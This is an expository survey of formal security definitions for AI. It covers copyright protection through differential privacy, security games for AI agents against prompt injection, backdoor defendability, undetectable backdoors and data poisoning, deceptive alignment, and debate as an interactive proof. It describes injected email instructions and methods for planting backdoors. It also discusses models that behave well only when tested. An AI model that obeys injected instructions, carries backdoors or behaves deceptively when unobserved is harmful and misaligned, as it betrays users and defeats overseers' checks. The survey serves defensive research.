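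To apply this to a copyrighted work c, we suppose the model were retrained without c or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, for every such c, she would produce something similar to c, or to any other work outside the training data, with probability at most β when using the retrained model. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies with probability at most κ when she uses the real model. The definition covers everything the user does with the model, including any number of prompts. Under a mild assumption about how many ways people can express an idea, it rules out models like the two above.

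Cohen proved that differentially private training satisfies this definition if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any copyrighted work. A golden dataset may contain the *Abbey Road* album cover or one parody of it, but not both. Removing a work then changes the dataset by at most one item, and differential privacy limits the effect of that change to a factor of e^ε. If ten items derived from the same work, the factor would be e^(10ε), as with the family in the tax survey. Adding up the risk over all N copyrighted works that the data draw on gives

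κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β

for the basic version of differential privacy.

Cohen's example has ε = 5 and N = 200,000, which makes the multiplier about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a one-in-ten risk of copying needs a β of about 3 × 10^-9. A bestselling novelist who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk needs about 3 × 10^-17. (Cohen gives 10^-6 and 10^-15, which are larger than his formula allows.) He guesses that a conscientious person could achieve between 10^-6 and 10^-9, so even the toast is close to the limit of what he thinks is achievable. He calls the result mostly theoretical but expects better bounds are possible. The formula counts in full even risks that will never arise, such as a photorealistic bird resembling the Cat in the Hat.

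The assumptions are also demanding. Cohen thinks that a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to train a major model from scratch is hopeless. He suggests using the method to fine-tune an existing model, or train it further, on a small dataset. But if the existing model has memorized a novel that isn't in the small dataset, a user who innocently receives a page of it doesn't count as blameless, and the theorem doesn't protect her.

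Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits that he has no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, only a strong belief that he could do it himself. He also leaves the law to define "similar", "ideas" and "derived from". He compares copyright protection to the broad goal of "security", and his own definition to a specific property such as IND-CPA.

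Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that definitions of this kind are both too strict, since they restrict fair use and the use of public-domain works, and too lenient, since a protected passage may appear in many training items. Cohen agrees that no formula can capture copyright law and chooses to be too strict. A definition that forbids some lawful copying can be improved later, but it must at least prevent verbatim copying.

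He also draws a practical rule from the theorem. The provider should pay for a model's infringing output if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could examine the data and testify about how often the work appeared, without having to reconstruct what the user was thinking.

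## A security game for AI agents

Cohen's copyright definition relies on the law to determine when two works are similar. AI agents need a comparable judgment for everything they do. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email client or a web browser. In a prompt injection, somebody hides an instruction in material the agent reads. For example, if a user asks for a summary of her inbox, and one email contains an instruction to forward her bank statement to a stranger, the agent may forward it.

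*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) presents a security game for AI agents. It follows the order Rogaway recommends, defining the syntax before the adversary.

### The system as a set of algorithms

The term AIOracle covers any chatbot, classifier or agent. In each round of training, an algorithm called GENERATE_DATA draws a corpus from the "source", which stands for all existing data, and LEARN uses the corpus to update the model. After training, INFER takes a prompt, a context and the model, and returns a result. The prompt comes from the user. The context is whatever else the system supplies, such as the developer's instructions or text that a tool has fetched.

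An agent's result can be a short program. If the user asks for a summary of her unread emails, INFER might return a program that fetches the emails, calls INFER again on their text and shows her the answer. The injected instruction enters at the second call.

A predicate, φ, takes a prompt, a context and the system's result, and returns 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless. Suppose a user asks when her next meeting is and the system replies that it is the one after her current meeting. The reply is correct but useless, so φ returns 0.

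### Completeness, security and advantage

The completeness game measures how well the system works without an attacker. The challenger trains the model on honest data. An algorithm B, which can read the source but not the model, picks a prompt and a context. The challenger runs INFER and applies φ to the result. The system is p-complete if φ returns 1 with probability at least p for every efficient B.

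In the security game, an adversary picks the prompt and wins if φ returns 0. She may have any of four further powers:

- *see_model*: she can inspect the model, after training or between rounds.
- *inject_learn*: she can replace the training data in some rounds.
- *inject_infer*: she can choose the context as well as the prompt.
- *black_box*: she can query the finished model before choosing her attack.

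Her advantage is

Adv = Pr[she wins] − (1 − p)

If a system fails 1% of the time unprovoked, the probability p that it doesn't fail is 0.99. If an adversary can make it fail 10% of the time, her advantage is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. A cryptographer would call that scheme broken, because the adversary can try again. With ten independent attempts, she succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

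"Unprovoked" failures can include ones caused by well-known prompt injections, because B can be any efficient algorithm, including one that writes them. An adversary whose only power is *inject_infer* is also a possible B, so the baseline already counts the failures she causes, and her advantage can't exceed zero. The adversary in the example must therefore have gained her 9 points from another power, such as querying the model. A system that always fails also gives the adversary no advantage, so a low advantage means little unless p is high.

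The game also has to exclude trivial wins. An adversary who controls all the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly and then ask whether they can. A second predicate, ψ, cancels such wins. But an adversary might instead plant altered recipes in the training data, so that an innocent question about a Swiss dish gets a dangerous answer. Although this adversary has also taught the model something and then asked for it, this case should count as an attack. Villa and colleagues say which information ψ should depend on but don't give a rule that separates the two cases.

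### A winning condition nobody can compute

In the indistinguishability game for encryption, the challenger decides the winner by comparing two bits. In the AI game, it has to evaluate φ, which Villa and colleagues state is "not implementable". No program can decide in general whether an answer is correct, useful and harmless. So the challenger can't finish the game, and nobody can measure the 10% in the example exactly. People could estimate it with human raters or another language model, but an adversary might fool them too.

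Semantic security also refers to functions that no computer can evaluate, but cryptographers could replace it with the equivalent indistinguishability game. Villa and colleagues have no such replacement for φ. A claim that some agent is secure would therefore do badly on Moni Naor's test for assumptions, which measures how easily people could check a refutation.

Different people can also choose different φ. If a developer wants a model to assert that elephants can fly, they can choose a φ that accepts this, and the model then counts as working correctly.

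One way around the problem is to test for something simpler, as one of the games in *AgentSecBench* (2026) does. The challenger picks a random string, and the adversary hides an instruction in a document telling the model to print it. She succeeds if the string appears in the model's output. A program can check this, and a model would almost never print a long random string by accident. But the check isn't the same as φ. A model that quotes the hidden instruction to warn the user about it would fail, and a model that ignores this instruction might still obey one to send money.

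Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, instead break the judgment into three questions: which inputs caused an action, where those inputs came from, and whether the action serves the user's task. For a cooking assistant, "Bake at 350°F" on a recipe website is a legitimate instruction, while "email all data" is an injection. They call the functions that answer these questions oracles and accept that perfect versions may not exist. Deciding whether an action serves the user's task is much like evaluating φ.

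Writing the parts as a formula makes them easier to check. Suppose the recipe website tells the assistant to pay with a particular card. Siu and colleagues count this as a violation because only the user may choose the card, even though paying serves the task. Their formula requires every action to serve the task. It also requires that either each instruction behind the action comes from an authorized source or the action serves the task. Any action that meets the first requirement also meets the second, so the rule about sources has no effect, and the formula doesn't count the card payment as a violation.

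### Combining a proposer and a checker

Villa and colleagues also prove a theorem about building a system from two parts. A "creative" AIOracle proposes a result, and a "boring" one accepts or rejects it after looking at the prompt, the context and the proposal. The user receives the proposal if the boring AIOracle accepts it and an empty reply otherwise. The two parts divide φ between them. For example, the creative AIOracle might only have to be helpful, while the boring one has to judge correctly whether the proposal is harmless.

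By the theorem, if both parts are complete and secure for their own tasks, the combination is complete and secure for φ. The proof is a reduction. If the user gets a bad result, either the proposer wasn't helpful or the checker misjudged the proposal, so an attack on the whole gives an attack on one of the parts. The combination's failure rate is therefore at most the sum of the parts' failure rates. If each part fails 1% of the time unprovoked, the combination fails at most 2% of the time. If an adversary can raise these rates to 10% for the proposer and 5% for the checker, the combination fails at most 15% of the time, and her advantage is at most 0.13.

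The proof sketch doesn't account for empty replies. Suppose the proposer answers every question in a helpful but harmful way, and a perfect checker rejects every answer. Neither part has failed at its own task, so by the theorem the combined system never fails, yet the user gets only empty replies. The theorem is right if φ accepts an empty reply whenever the checker correctly rejects an answer, but a system that never answers is hardly useful. Otherwise, the bound needs another term for how often the proposer produces something the checker should reject. An adversary might be able to increase that rate, and so shut the system down without getting anything harmful past the checker.

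The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the checker judges harmlessness correctly even when the adversary attacks it directly. The proposals it checks come from a model that the adversary may have manipulated, and it has to evaluate part of φ, which nobody can program. Villa and colleagues expect the checker to be about as complex as the proposer, and results on the limits of output filters suggest that this may be unavoidable.

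The CBC-MAC theorem has the same form, since it also assumes that a component, the block cipher, is secure. But anyone can run the security game for a block cipher, and cryptographers have spent decades attacking DES and AES. Nobody has comparable evidence about a checker for harmlessness.

Conseca, a design for controlling agents, writes a policy for each task and checks every proposed action against it. Villa and colleagues count it as an example of their two-part construction. They point out that an agent influenced by an attacker could propose a series of actions that each look harmless but together do damage. Even a good checker can catch this only if it also receives the earlier actions and evaluates the whole series.

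### Does confidential training data make a model useless?

Villa and colleagues claim that existing approaches to keeping training data confidential "fundamentally conflict with completeness". They define confidentiality with a game closely related to differential privacy. The adversary chooses all but one of n training items and two candidates for the last one. The challenger flips a coin to decide which candidate to include, then trains the model. The adversary inspects the model and guesses which candidate was included. If she is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε, the training data is confidential to that degree. The challenger can run this game because it only has to compare two bits, the coin flip and the guess.

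For the proof, consider a model that learns to tell cats from dogs from n labelled pictures. Swap the label on one picture, then on a second, and so on until every cat is called a dog and every dog a cat. By the confidentiality requirement, each swap changes the probability of any particular answer by at most 2ε. If the model was right with probability p at the start, it should be just as good at learning the swapped names. Its probability of calling a cat a "cat" must therefore fall from p to 1 − p over the n swaps. So 2p − 1 is at most 2nε, which gives

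p ≤ 1/2 + nε

Goldwasser and Micali's argument for long messages works the same way, changing one bit at a time. With 10,000 pictures and an ε of 2^-40, the model is right at most 50.000001% of the time, which is practically no better than a coin flip.

But suppose ε is 0.01, so that the adversary guesses right 51% of the time. The formula's upper bound on p is then 100.5, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. The bound stops limiting the model once ε reaches 1/(2n), or 0.00005 in this example. So there is no longer a conflict if we allow a constant advantage.

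A simple program shows that the two goals are compatible at that point. Suppose it can already sort pictures into two piles and only has to learn which pile is called "cat". It picks one training picture at random, uses its label to name the piles, stores those names, and discards everything else. If the labels are correct, the program is always right. Replacing one of the 10,000 pictures affects what the program stores only if it picks that picture, so the adversary guesses right at most 50.005% of the time.

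The proof therefore rules out a useful model with negligible ε, which is the standard for encryption. Differential privacy does not require its own parameter to be negligible. When that parameter is 0.1, as in the insurance example, the adversary can be right up to 52.5% of the time.

Villa and colleagues conclude that designers should protect only confidential data, for instance by removing it before training or by having φ reject results that reveal it. This is sensible because most training data isn't secret. But once φ includes confidentiality, the challenger can no longer run the game.

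### Rules about where information may go

Other researchers define security by where information comes from and where it goes, rather than by judging results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels every piece of data an agent handles. One label shows whether the data comes from a trusted source, and another shows who may read it. Labels carry over to anything the agent derives from the data. If Ann, Bea and Carl may read one document, and Bea, Carl and Dan may read another, only Bea and Carl may read a summary of both.

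Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels against a policy. A typical policy forbids the agent from taking consequential actions prompted by untrusted text, or sending data to people who aren't allowed to read it. The program doesn't have to understand the text, so a cleverly worded email can't change the result of the check.

An agent that has read an untrusted email could then do little, so FIDES hides the text from the model that plans the task. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize her latest emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model fetches the emails but receives only a placeholder for their text. It calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarize the hidden text, then sends the summary without reading it. An injected instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it can't change the recipient.

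Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks, using the older model GPT-4o. A basic agent without a policy carried out 152 injected instructions, while FIDES with its policy carried out none. This result partly follows from the setup, because the researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted whenever some attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know in advance which types attackers would use.

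The protection also lowered the success rate on banking tasks without any attack, from 98.8% for the basic agent to 52.5% for FIDES. Many of these tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, completed more tasks under the same policy.

Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee called explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent passes on directly but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent orders a taxi only when a private calendar shows a hospital visit, the taxi company can learn about the visit from the order. The model also leaves out timing and the length of network packets, which were enough to reveal the topics of chatbot conversations.

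Noninterference is a stronger property that also covers the taxi. It requires that changing the secret data not change what an outsider sees. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents and proves a version of noninterference for every program in it, including programs the agent writes as it runs. The proofs, which a computer has checked in Lean, apply directly to the software that runs the agent. This removes one kind of model mismatch, the kind that undermined the SSH proof, but the guarantee still covers only what the labels cover. The theorem also allows a program to leak information by whether it finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

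### Comparing an agent with one that can't be fooled

Noninterference forbids some things users want. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A stranger who asks will learn about her private appointments, so the assistant violates noninterference by doing what she told it to do. Programmers can write exceptions, but they need different ones for each task.

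*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) avoids the exceptions by comparing the agent with a reference agent. The reference agent carries out the same plan under the same controls, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an injection never lets an attacker distinguish two values of the secret data that he couldn't distinguish with any input to the reference agent. Semantic security relies on a similar comparison, and neither definition has to specify what a good answer is.

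If an attacker emails Alice's assistant telling it to send her calendar and it obeys, this isn't a leak, because the attacker could have got the calendar from the reference agent by asking for a meeting. If the email also gets the assistant to reveal a password reset code, that is a leak, because no request would make the reference agent reveal one.

Dongol proves that one simple control is enough for a broad class of agents. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the control permanently removes every tool that an injection could misuse. If the control acts any later, an injected instruction can use the tools before they are removed. The theorem covers any plan and any choice of which text the model mistakes for instructions. It assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or on the control's responses. The proofs,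 which a computer has also checked, fill about 31,600 lines.

Whether an agent is secure can depend on what the attacker observes. Suppose Alice must approve the exact text of each message, and an injection makes the agent try to send a private note just before her approved reply goes out. The control blocks the note unless it is identical to the reply, in which case the message goes out one step early. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing, but one who also sees when they arrive learns whether the note matches the reply. Dongol therefore proves this agent secure against the first attacker and insecure against the second.

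A control that blocks every tool call also makes an agent relatively secure, so a separate test is needed to check whether the agent still completes its tasks. The definition applies only to agents that commit to a plan before reading anything untrusted. Many agents let the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no plan for a reference agent to follow. The definition also covers only leaks, so an agent is still relatively secure if an injected instruction makes it delete all of its user's files and the attacker learns nothing from it.

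## Hidden triggers in trained models: a game between attacker and defender

A prompt injection reaches an agent from outside, but training can also leave a fault in the model itself that appears only on rare inputs. Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such faults. Suppose a model behaves well in n tests and then faces m similar situations in use. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in use is m/(m + n + 1). After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next million uses is still about one half. This calculation assumes that the situations in use resemble the tests, but a model that can distinguish tests from real use might behave well only in the tests.

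### Searching for descriptions of bad inputs

In adversarial training, developers use a second system, the adversary, to search for inputs on which a model behaves badly, and then train the model to behave better on them. But some inputs are too hard to construct. Nobody has factored RSA-2048, for example, a published product of two large primes. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors would pass every test, but might misbehave once somebody publishes them. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe an input, such as "a message containing the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing it.

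Evan Hubinger, then at OpenAI, developed the proposal the same year. He suggested penalizing the model by

P(the description fits an input in use) × P(the model acts unacceptably, if it fits)

If the factors have a 1% chance of turning up and the model would then certainly misbehave, the penalty is 0.01.

Somebody has to judge what counts as behaving "unacceptably". Honest mistakes and useless answers are acceptable, so this is easier than evaluating φ, the predicate for good results that nobody can program. But the judge has to predict what the model would do in situations nobody can create, and the model may be trying to look harmless. Hubinger wanted to use a strengthened version of the model as the judge, with humans involved at least at first. He thought the approach was unlikely to work without good tools for understanding a model's internals.

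The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a variant in which researchers estimate how likely a given process for generating inputs is to produce one that leads to catastrophe. They don't have to find or describe such an input, but they still need a test for what counts as catastrophic.

### The defendability game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for such a judge by comparing two models. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a particular input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. For simplicity, the models in the paper's game answer only 0 or 1 and belong to a known class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

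1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model f from F.
2. The challenger draws a random trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored model f\* from F. It must disagree with f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The challenger flips a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f\* with x\*.
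5. The defender accepts or rejects. He wins if he accepts the clean pair or rejects the backdoored one. He also wins if f\* breaks the rule in step 3.

The defender can read the complete description of the model he receives and test it on randomly drawn inputs. He can win half the time by guessing. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

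The challenger can decide who won because it knows which pair it handed over. It can run both models on x\* to see whether they disagree, and it can estimate by sampling how often they disagree elsewhere, unless ε is too small. The game treats the original model as correct, so nobody has to decide whether an answer is harmful. The drawback is that a fault already in the original doesn't count as a backdoor.

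### Why the trigger has to be random

Suppose each model in F accepts one four-digit PIN and rejects the other 9,999, and all PINs are equally likely as inputs. The original model accepts 2580, and the challenger draws 7312 as the trigger. The original rejects 7312, so the backdoored model has to accept it. The only model in F that accepts 7312 rejects 2580, so the two models disagree on two of the 10,000 PINs, and the attack is allowed if ε is at least 1/5,000.

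The defender can reject any input that the model accepts. A clean model accepts a random PIN with probability 1 in 10,000, and the backdoored model accepts its trigger unless the trigger happens to be 2580, so the defender wins 99.99% of the time.

If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing the original model, she could choose an original that accepts 7312 and a backdoored model that accepts some other random PIN. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would receive a model that accepts one random PIN, together with an unrelated random input, so he could only guess which model he had. The backdoor would remove a special case from the original instead of adding one. An attacker who could choose the trigger herself could do the same by picking a random PIN. Defence is possible because the attacker has to commit to the original first and then insert a backdoor at a place she didn't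 choose.

### Defence by voting

The rule for PINs applies only to that class. Christiano and colleagues give a general strategy, in which the defender predicts what a normal model would answer and compares the prediction with the answer he got.

Suppose he receives the model that accepts only 7312, and the input is 7312. He draws 1,000 random PINs and records the model's answers. About 90% of the time, the sample doesn't include 7312, so every recorded answer is "reject" and he predicts "reject" for 7312. About 10% of the time, the sample includes 7312, and he predicts "accept". He repeats this with 100 fresh samples and gets roughly 90 votes for "reject" and 10 for "accept". The model's actual answer is "accept", which differs from the majority vote, so he rejects the pair. With a clean model and an ordinary PIN, the votes and the model's answer would all be "reject", and he would accept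 the pair.

With 10,000 PINs per sample, 63% of the samples would contain the trigger, so the majority would give the backdoored answer. Too few PINs per sample would make predictions for more complicated classes unreliable.

How many examples he needs depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which measures how flexible it is. This is the largest number of inputs on which the models in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For the PIN class it is 1. Some model accepts 7312 and some model rejects it, but no model accepts both 7312 and 2580. If the VC dimension is d and computation is unlimited, the defender can win with probability at least

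1 − 15dε

and some attacker can hold him to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these values are above one half. For d = 10 and ε = 1/10,000, his best possible success rate is therefore between 98.5% and 99.96%.

The attacker's strategy uses d inputs, where d is the VC dimension of the class of models, chosen so that the class contains a model for every possible pattern of answers on them. If the attacker changes the answer on one of these inputs, the result matches another model in the class, which looks just as normal as the original. Defence therefore requires ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, to be small compared with 1/d. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the defender's guarantee would beat guessing only if the backdoor affected fewer than one input in 30 billion.

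### Defenders with limited computing power

The prediction method behind the general theorem takes exponential time. A realistic defender needs a faster one, and has one if the class is efficiently learnable. A class is efficiently learnable if an algorithm can take a reasonable number of random labelled examples and, with high probability, quickly produce a program that is right on nearly all inputs. The defender can run that algorithm on each sample and combine the resulting programs' outputs by vote. Christiano and colleagues therefore prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

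The converse is false, at least in the random oracle model. A class of 2^n random functions of n-bit inputs can't be learned efficiently from examples, because the functions' answers follow no pattern. But any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function that almost matches the original, and the defender can win by accepting everything.

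No efficient defence exists for general circuits of polynomial size, which can represent any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length, if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can scramble circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behaviour.

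The attacker starts with a keyed function whose answers look random to anyone without the key, and publishes an obfuscated circuit for it. When she learns the trigger, she "punctures" the key, so that it works everywhere except on the trigger. She then writes the wrong answer for the trigger into the circuit and obfuscates the result. The defender can't notice the change, and a third circuit, with the punctured key and the right answer written in, shows why. It behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. It differs from the backdoored circuit in a single answer, and nobody without the full key can tell whether that answer is right. No efficient defender therefore does noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win, because the backdoor affects only one input in 2^n.

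Decision trees are a more encouraging case. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can run the tree once on the given input and reject the input if the leaf is unusually deep.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more. A random input reaches any particular leaf that deep with probability at most 1/131,072, so false alarms occur less than 1% of the time. Suppose also that the attacker may change the tree's output on at most one input in 10 billion. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. These inputs can make up at most one in 10 billion, so the trigger's depths in the two trees must add up to at least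 34. The trigger is random, so its depth in the original tree is almost always 16 or less. Its depth in the backdoored tree is then at least 18, and the defender rejects it.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this mechanistic, because it examines how the model computes its answer. They would like mechanistic defences for other classes, but the obvious ones can fail. For formulas built from AND and OR gates, the defender might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor on a single input, yet every gate in it receives every combination at least an eighth of the time on random inputs, so no combination looks unusual. Simplifying the formula exposes the backdoor, which suggests that a defender might have to simplify a model before inspecting it.

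### Backdoors that nobody can detect in advance

The defender in this game sees the trigger when it arrives, but a bank that buys a loan-approval model would prefer to know whether it has a backdoor before using it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that this can be impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. A malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model and then get any application approved by changing it slightly. No efficient tester can find the backdoor by submitting inputs and looking at the answers. For certain simple kinds of network, the bank can't detect the backdoor even if it inspects all the weights and the training data.

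Further training may not help either, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some of these backdoors survive it. Their results also limit what anyone can certify about a model, because a network that is robust to small changes in its inputs may be indistinguishable from one that a small change can fool on every input. The researchers suggest verifying the training process, including its random choices, or adding noise to each input before the model processes it. But the noise has to be large enough to disrupt the trigger, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that withstands it.

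### From planted triggers to learned misbehaviour

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop cooperating when those signs are missing. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f\* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which f\* misbehaves. Recognizing triggers as they arrive would be useful because developers can run a monitor alongside a deployed model.

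The analogy with a deceptive model is weakest at the assumption the theorems rely on most, that the trigger is drawn at random. The inputs on which a deceptive model misbehaves depend instead on its architecture and training data, and might include, say, every message dated after its training ended. The voting defence could then fail badly. It involves training new models on the suspect model's answers and relies on them turning out normal. But if ordinary training produced the deceptive model, it might also produce deceptive voters, which would agree with the model they are supposed to check.

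Christiano and colleagues see more promise in a second strategy. The defender draws a random model from those that behave much like the one he received, and checks whether the two agree on the input. This gives nearly the same guarantee as voting without learning a new model from scratch. They hope that approximate versions could also detect odd behaviour in the original model, which the game does not cover. They also expect mechanistic defences to carry over well, if a defender can find the part of the model that detects whether it is in training.

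The negative result about circuits is also an imperfect guide to trained models. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, although trained networks are hard to read for other reasons. Developers know much more than the defender in the game, since they have the training data and can record the whole training process. In the circuit construction, anyone with the original key could easily find the trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore want versions of the game in which the defender learns how the model was made.

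### Progress on the open problems

In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which funds research in this area, lists six open problems about backdoors. Four are to define defendability better, find conditions under which defence is possible, determine whether further training removes backdoors, and identify other methods that might work. The other two are more specific. One is to find a natural class of models that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and the other is to plant undetectable backdoors in networks with less special structure than the 2022 constructions needed.

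Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) made clear progress on the last of these in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their result covers a large class of deep networks, but the first layer must be random and fixed, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies when defence is possible against attackers who can only poison the training data. Such an attacker uses labelled examples to teach the model a secret rule for recognizing triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure to get a trigger detector. So the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

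Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together as they got more examples. When the rule depended on a problem closely related to the noisy equations in ML-KEM, neither did better than chance. The theorem doesn't apply to the attackers in the earlier constructions, who choose the model's function or its random numbers directly. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, which in practice might come only from deliberate attack tests or after an incident. With a deceptive model, nobody would have labelled any triggers.

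Another approach is to repair a model's answers without checking whether it has a backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues developed a theory of such repairs, with efficient methods for models that are close to simple functions such as linear ones. If the clean model f is linear, for example, the defender can compute f(x) as f(x + r) − f(r) for a random r. The defender never gives the model the suspicious input x, so a trigger at x has no effect. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) points out that the theory requires a very well-behaved model, and examines how to train one efficiently. Known algorithms can learn from well-behaved classes, but the model they produce may lie outside the class and be easy to fool.

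Researchers still appear to be looking for a natural class that is defendable but not learnable. Decision trees can't yet be counted as an example, because nobody seems to know whether they are efficiently learnable from uniformly random examples. Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits with very few layers as a candidate. Under a standard assumption these are not efficiently learnable, so an efficient defence for them would have to work without learning a replacement model.

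## Debate: supervision stated as an interactive proof

Unlike the backdoor game, which compares two models, training AI systems on human feedback requires someone to decide whether an answer is good. This gets harder as the systems take on work that people can't easily check. Debate is a proposal for training AI systems on such work. Two AI systems argue before a judge less capable than either of them, and the one that convinces the judge gets the reward. The idea draws on interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985.

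In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. Suppose the receiver in Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme wants to convince a sender that 6 is not a square modulo 77, without revealing her secret primes. The sender secretly flips a coin and encrypts the result by sending r² for heads or 6r² for tails, for a random r. The receiver then has to say how the coin landed, and she always answers correctly because she can decrypt the number with her primes.

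If she had published 15 instead, which is the square of 13 modulo 77, the sender would send r² or 15r², such as 4 or 60. Both are squares modulo 77, and a random square multiplied by 15 is still a random square, so no amount of computing would tell her how the coin fell. She would guess right half the time, and her chance of passing 20 rounds would be about one in a million.

A proof system needs completeness, which means that the prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and soundness, which means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with small probability. In the example, the sender only multiplies and flips coins, yet soundness holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. People who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves would like to be in the sender's position.

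### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to help the verifier. Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and both systems learn by playing against copies of themselves. After training, people can use the answers without running the debate.

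Suppose Alice claims there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 above. The first number is right, so Bob challenges the second. She splits it into 6 primes from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and Bob challenges the 5. After a few more rounds she has to claim that 91 is prime, and the judge finds that it is 7 × 13. The judge has only added small numbers and checked one candidate. For all numbers of up to 100 digits, the same debate would take about 330 rounds, even though there are far too many primes to list.

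In debate, completeness means that a debater with a true claim can win against any opponent. Soundness means that some opponent can beat any debater with a false claim. This soundness is weaker than in the coin example, where the sender needed no help, because the judge relies on Bob to find the lie and to want to expose it.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) argues that debate's assumption of two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, may be unrealistic, and develops proofs that use a single prover. Existing single-prover methods fail when the computation has to consult human judgment. The new methods allow this, but only if a small fraction of wrong judgments would not change the final answer, or if the judgments follow a particular algebraic pattern.

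### What the complexity theorem says about people

A judge who can only check a finished answer is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions have short, checkable proofs. Irving and colleagues showed that debate extends this to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For any such problem, a polynomial-time judge can oversee a debate of polynomial length that the debater with the right answer wins if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE includes perfect play in board games with a limit on the number of turns, and complexity theorists believe it is far larger than NP.

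*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, for any problem debate can decide, the judge needs to look at only a small part of the transcript. The number of places the judge checks grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of places. In the proof, Alice also writes out the judge's computation, and Bob points to the step where he says it goes wrong.

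In these theorems the judge is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem, and it never makes a mistake. A human judge might believe a false statement in the last round, or find that a question about a research plan doesn't break down into steps that anyone can check. Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only". Their hope for human judges rests on a separate claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say experiments must determine whether it holds in any particular setting.

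### Obfuscated arguments

The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, refuting a false claim can take far more computation than making one. Suppose N is the product of two large secret primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test which shows that N is not prime, so he knows that one of her ten claims is false, but he would have to factor N to find out which.

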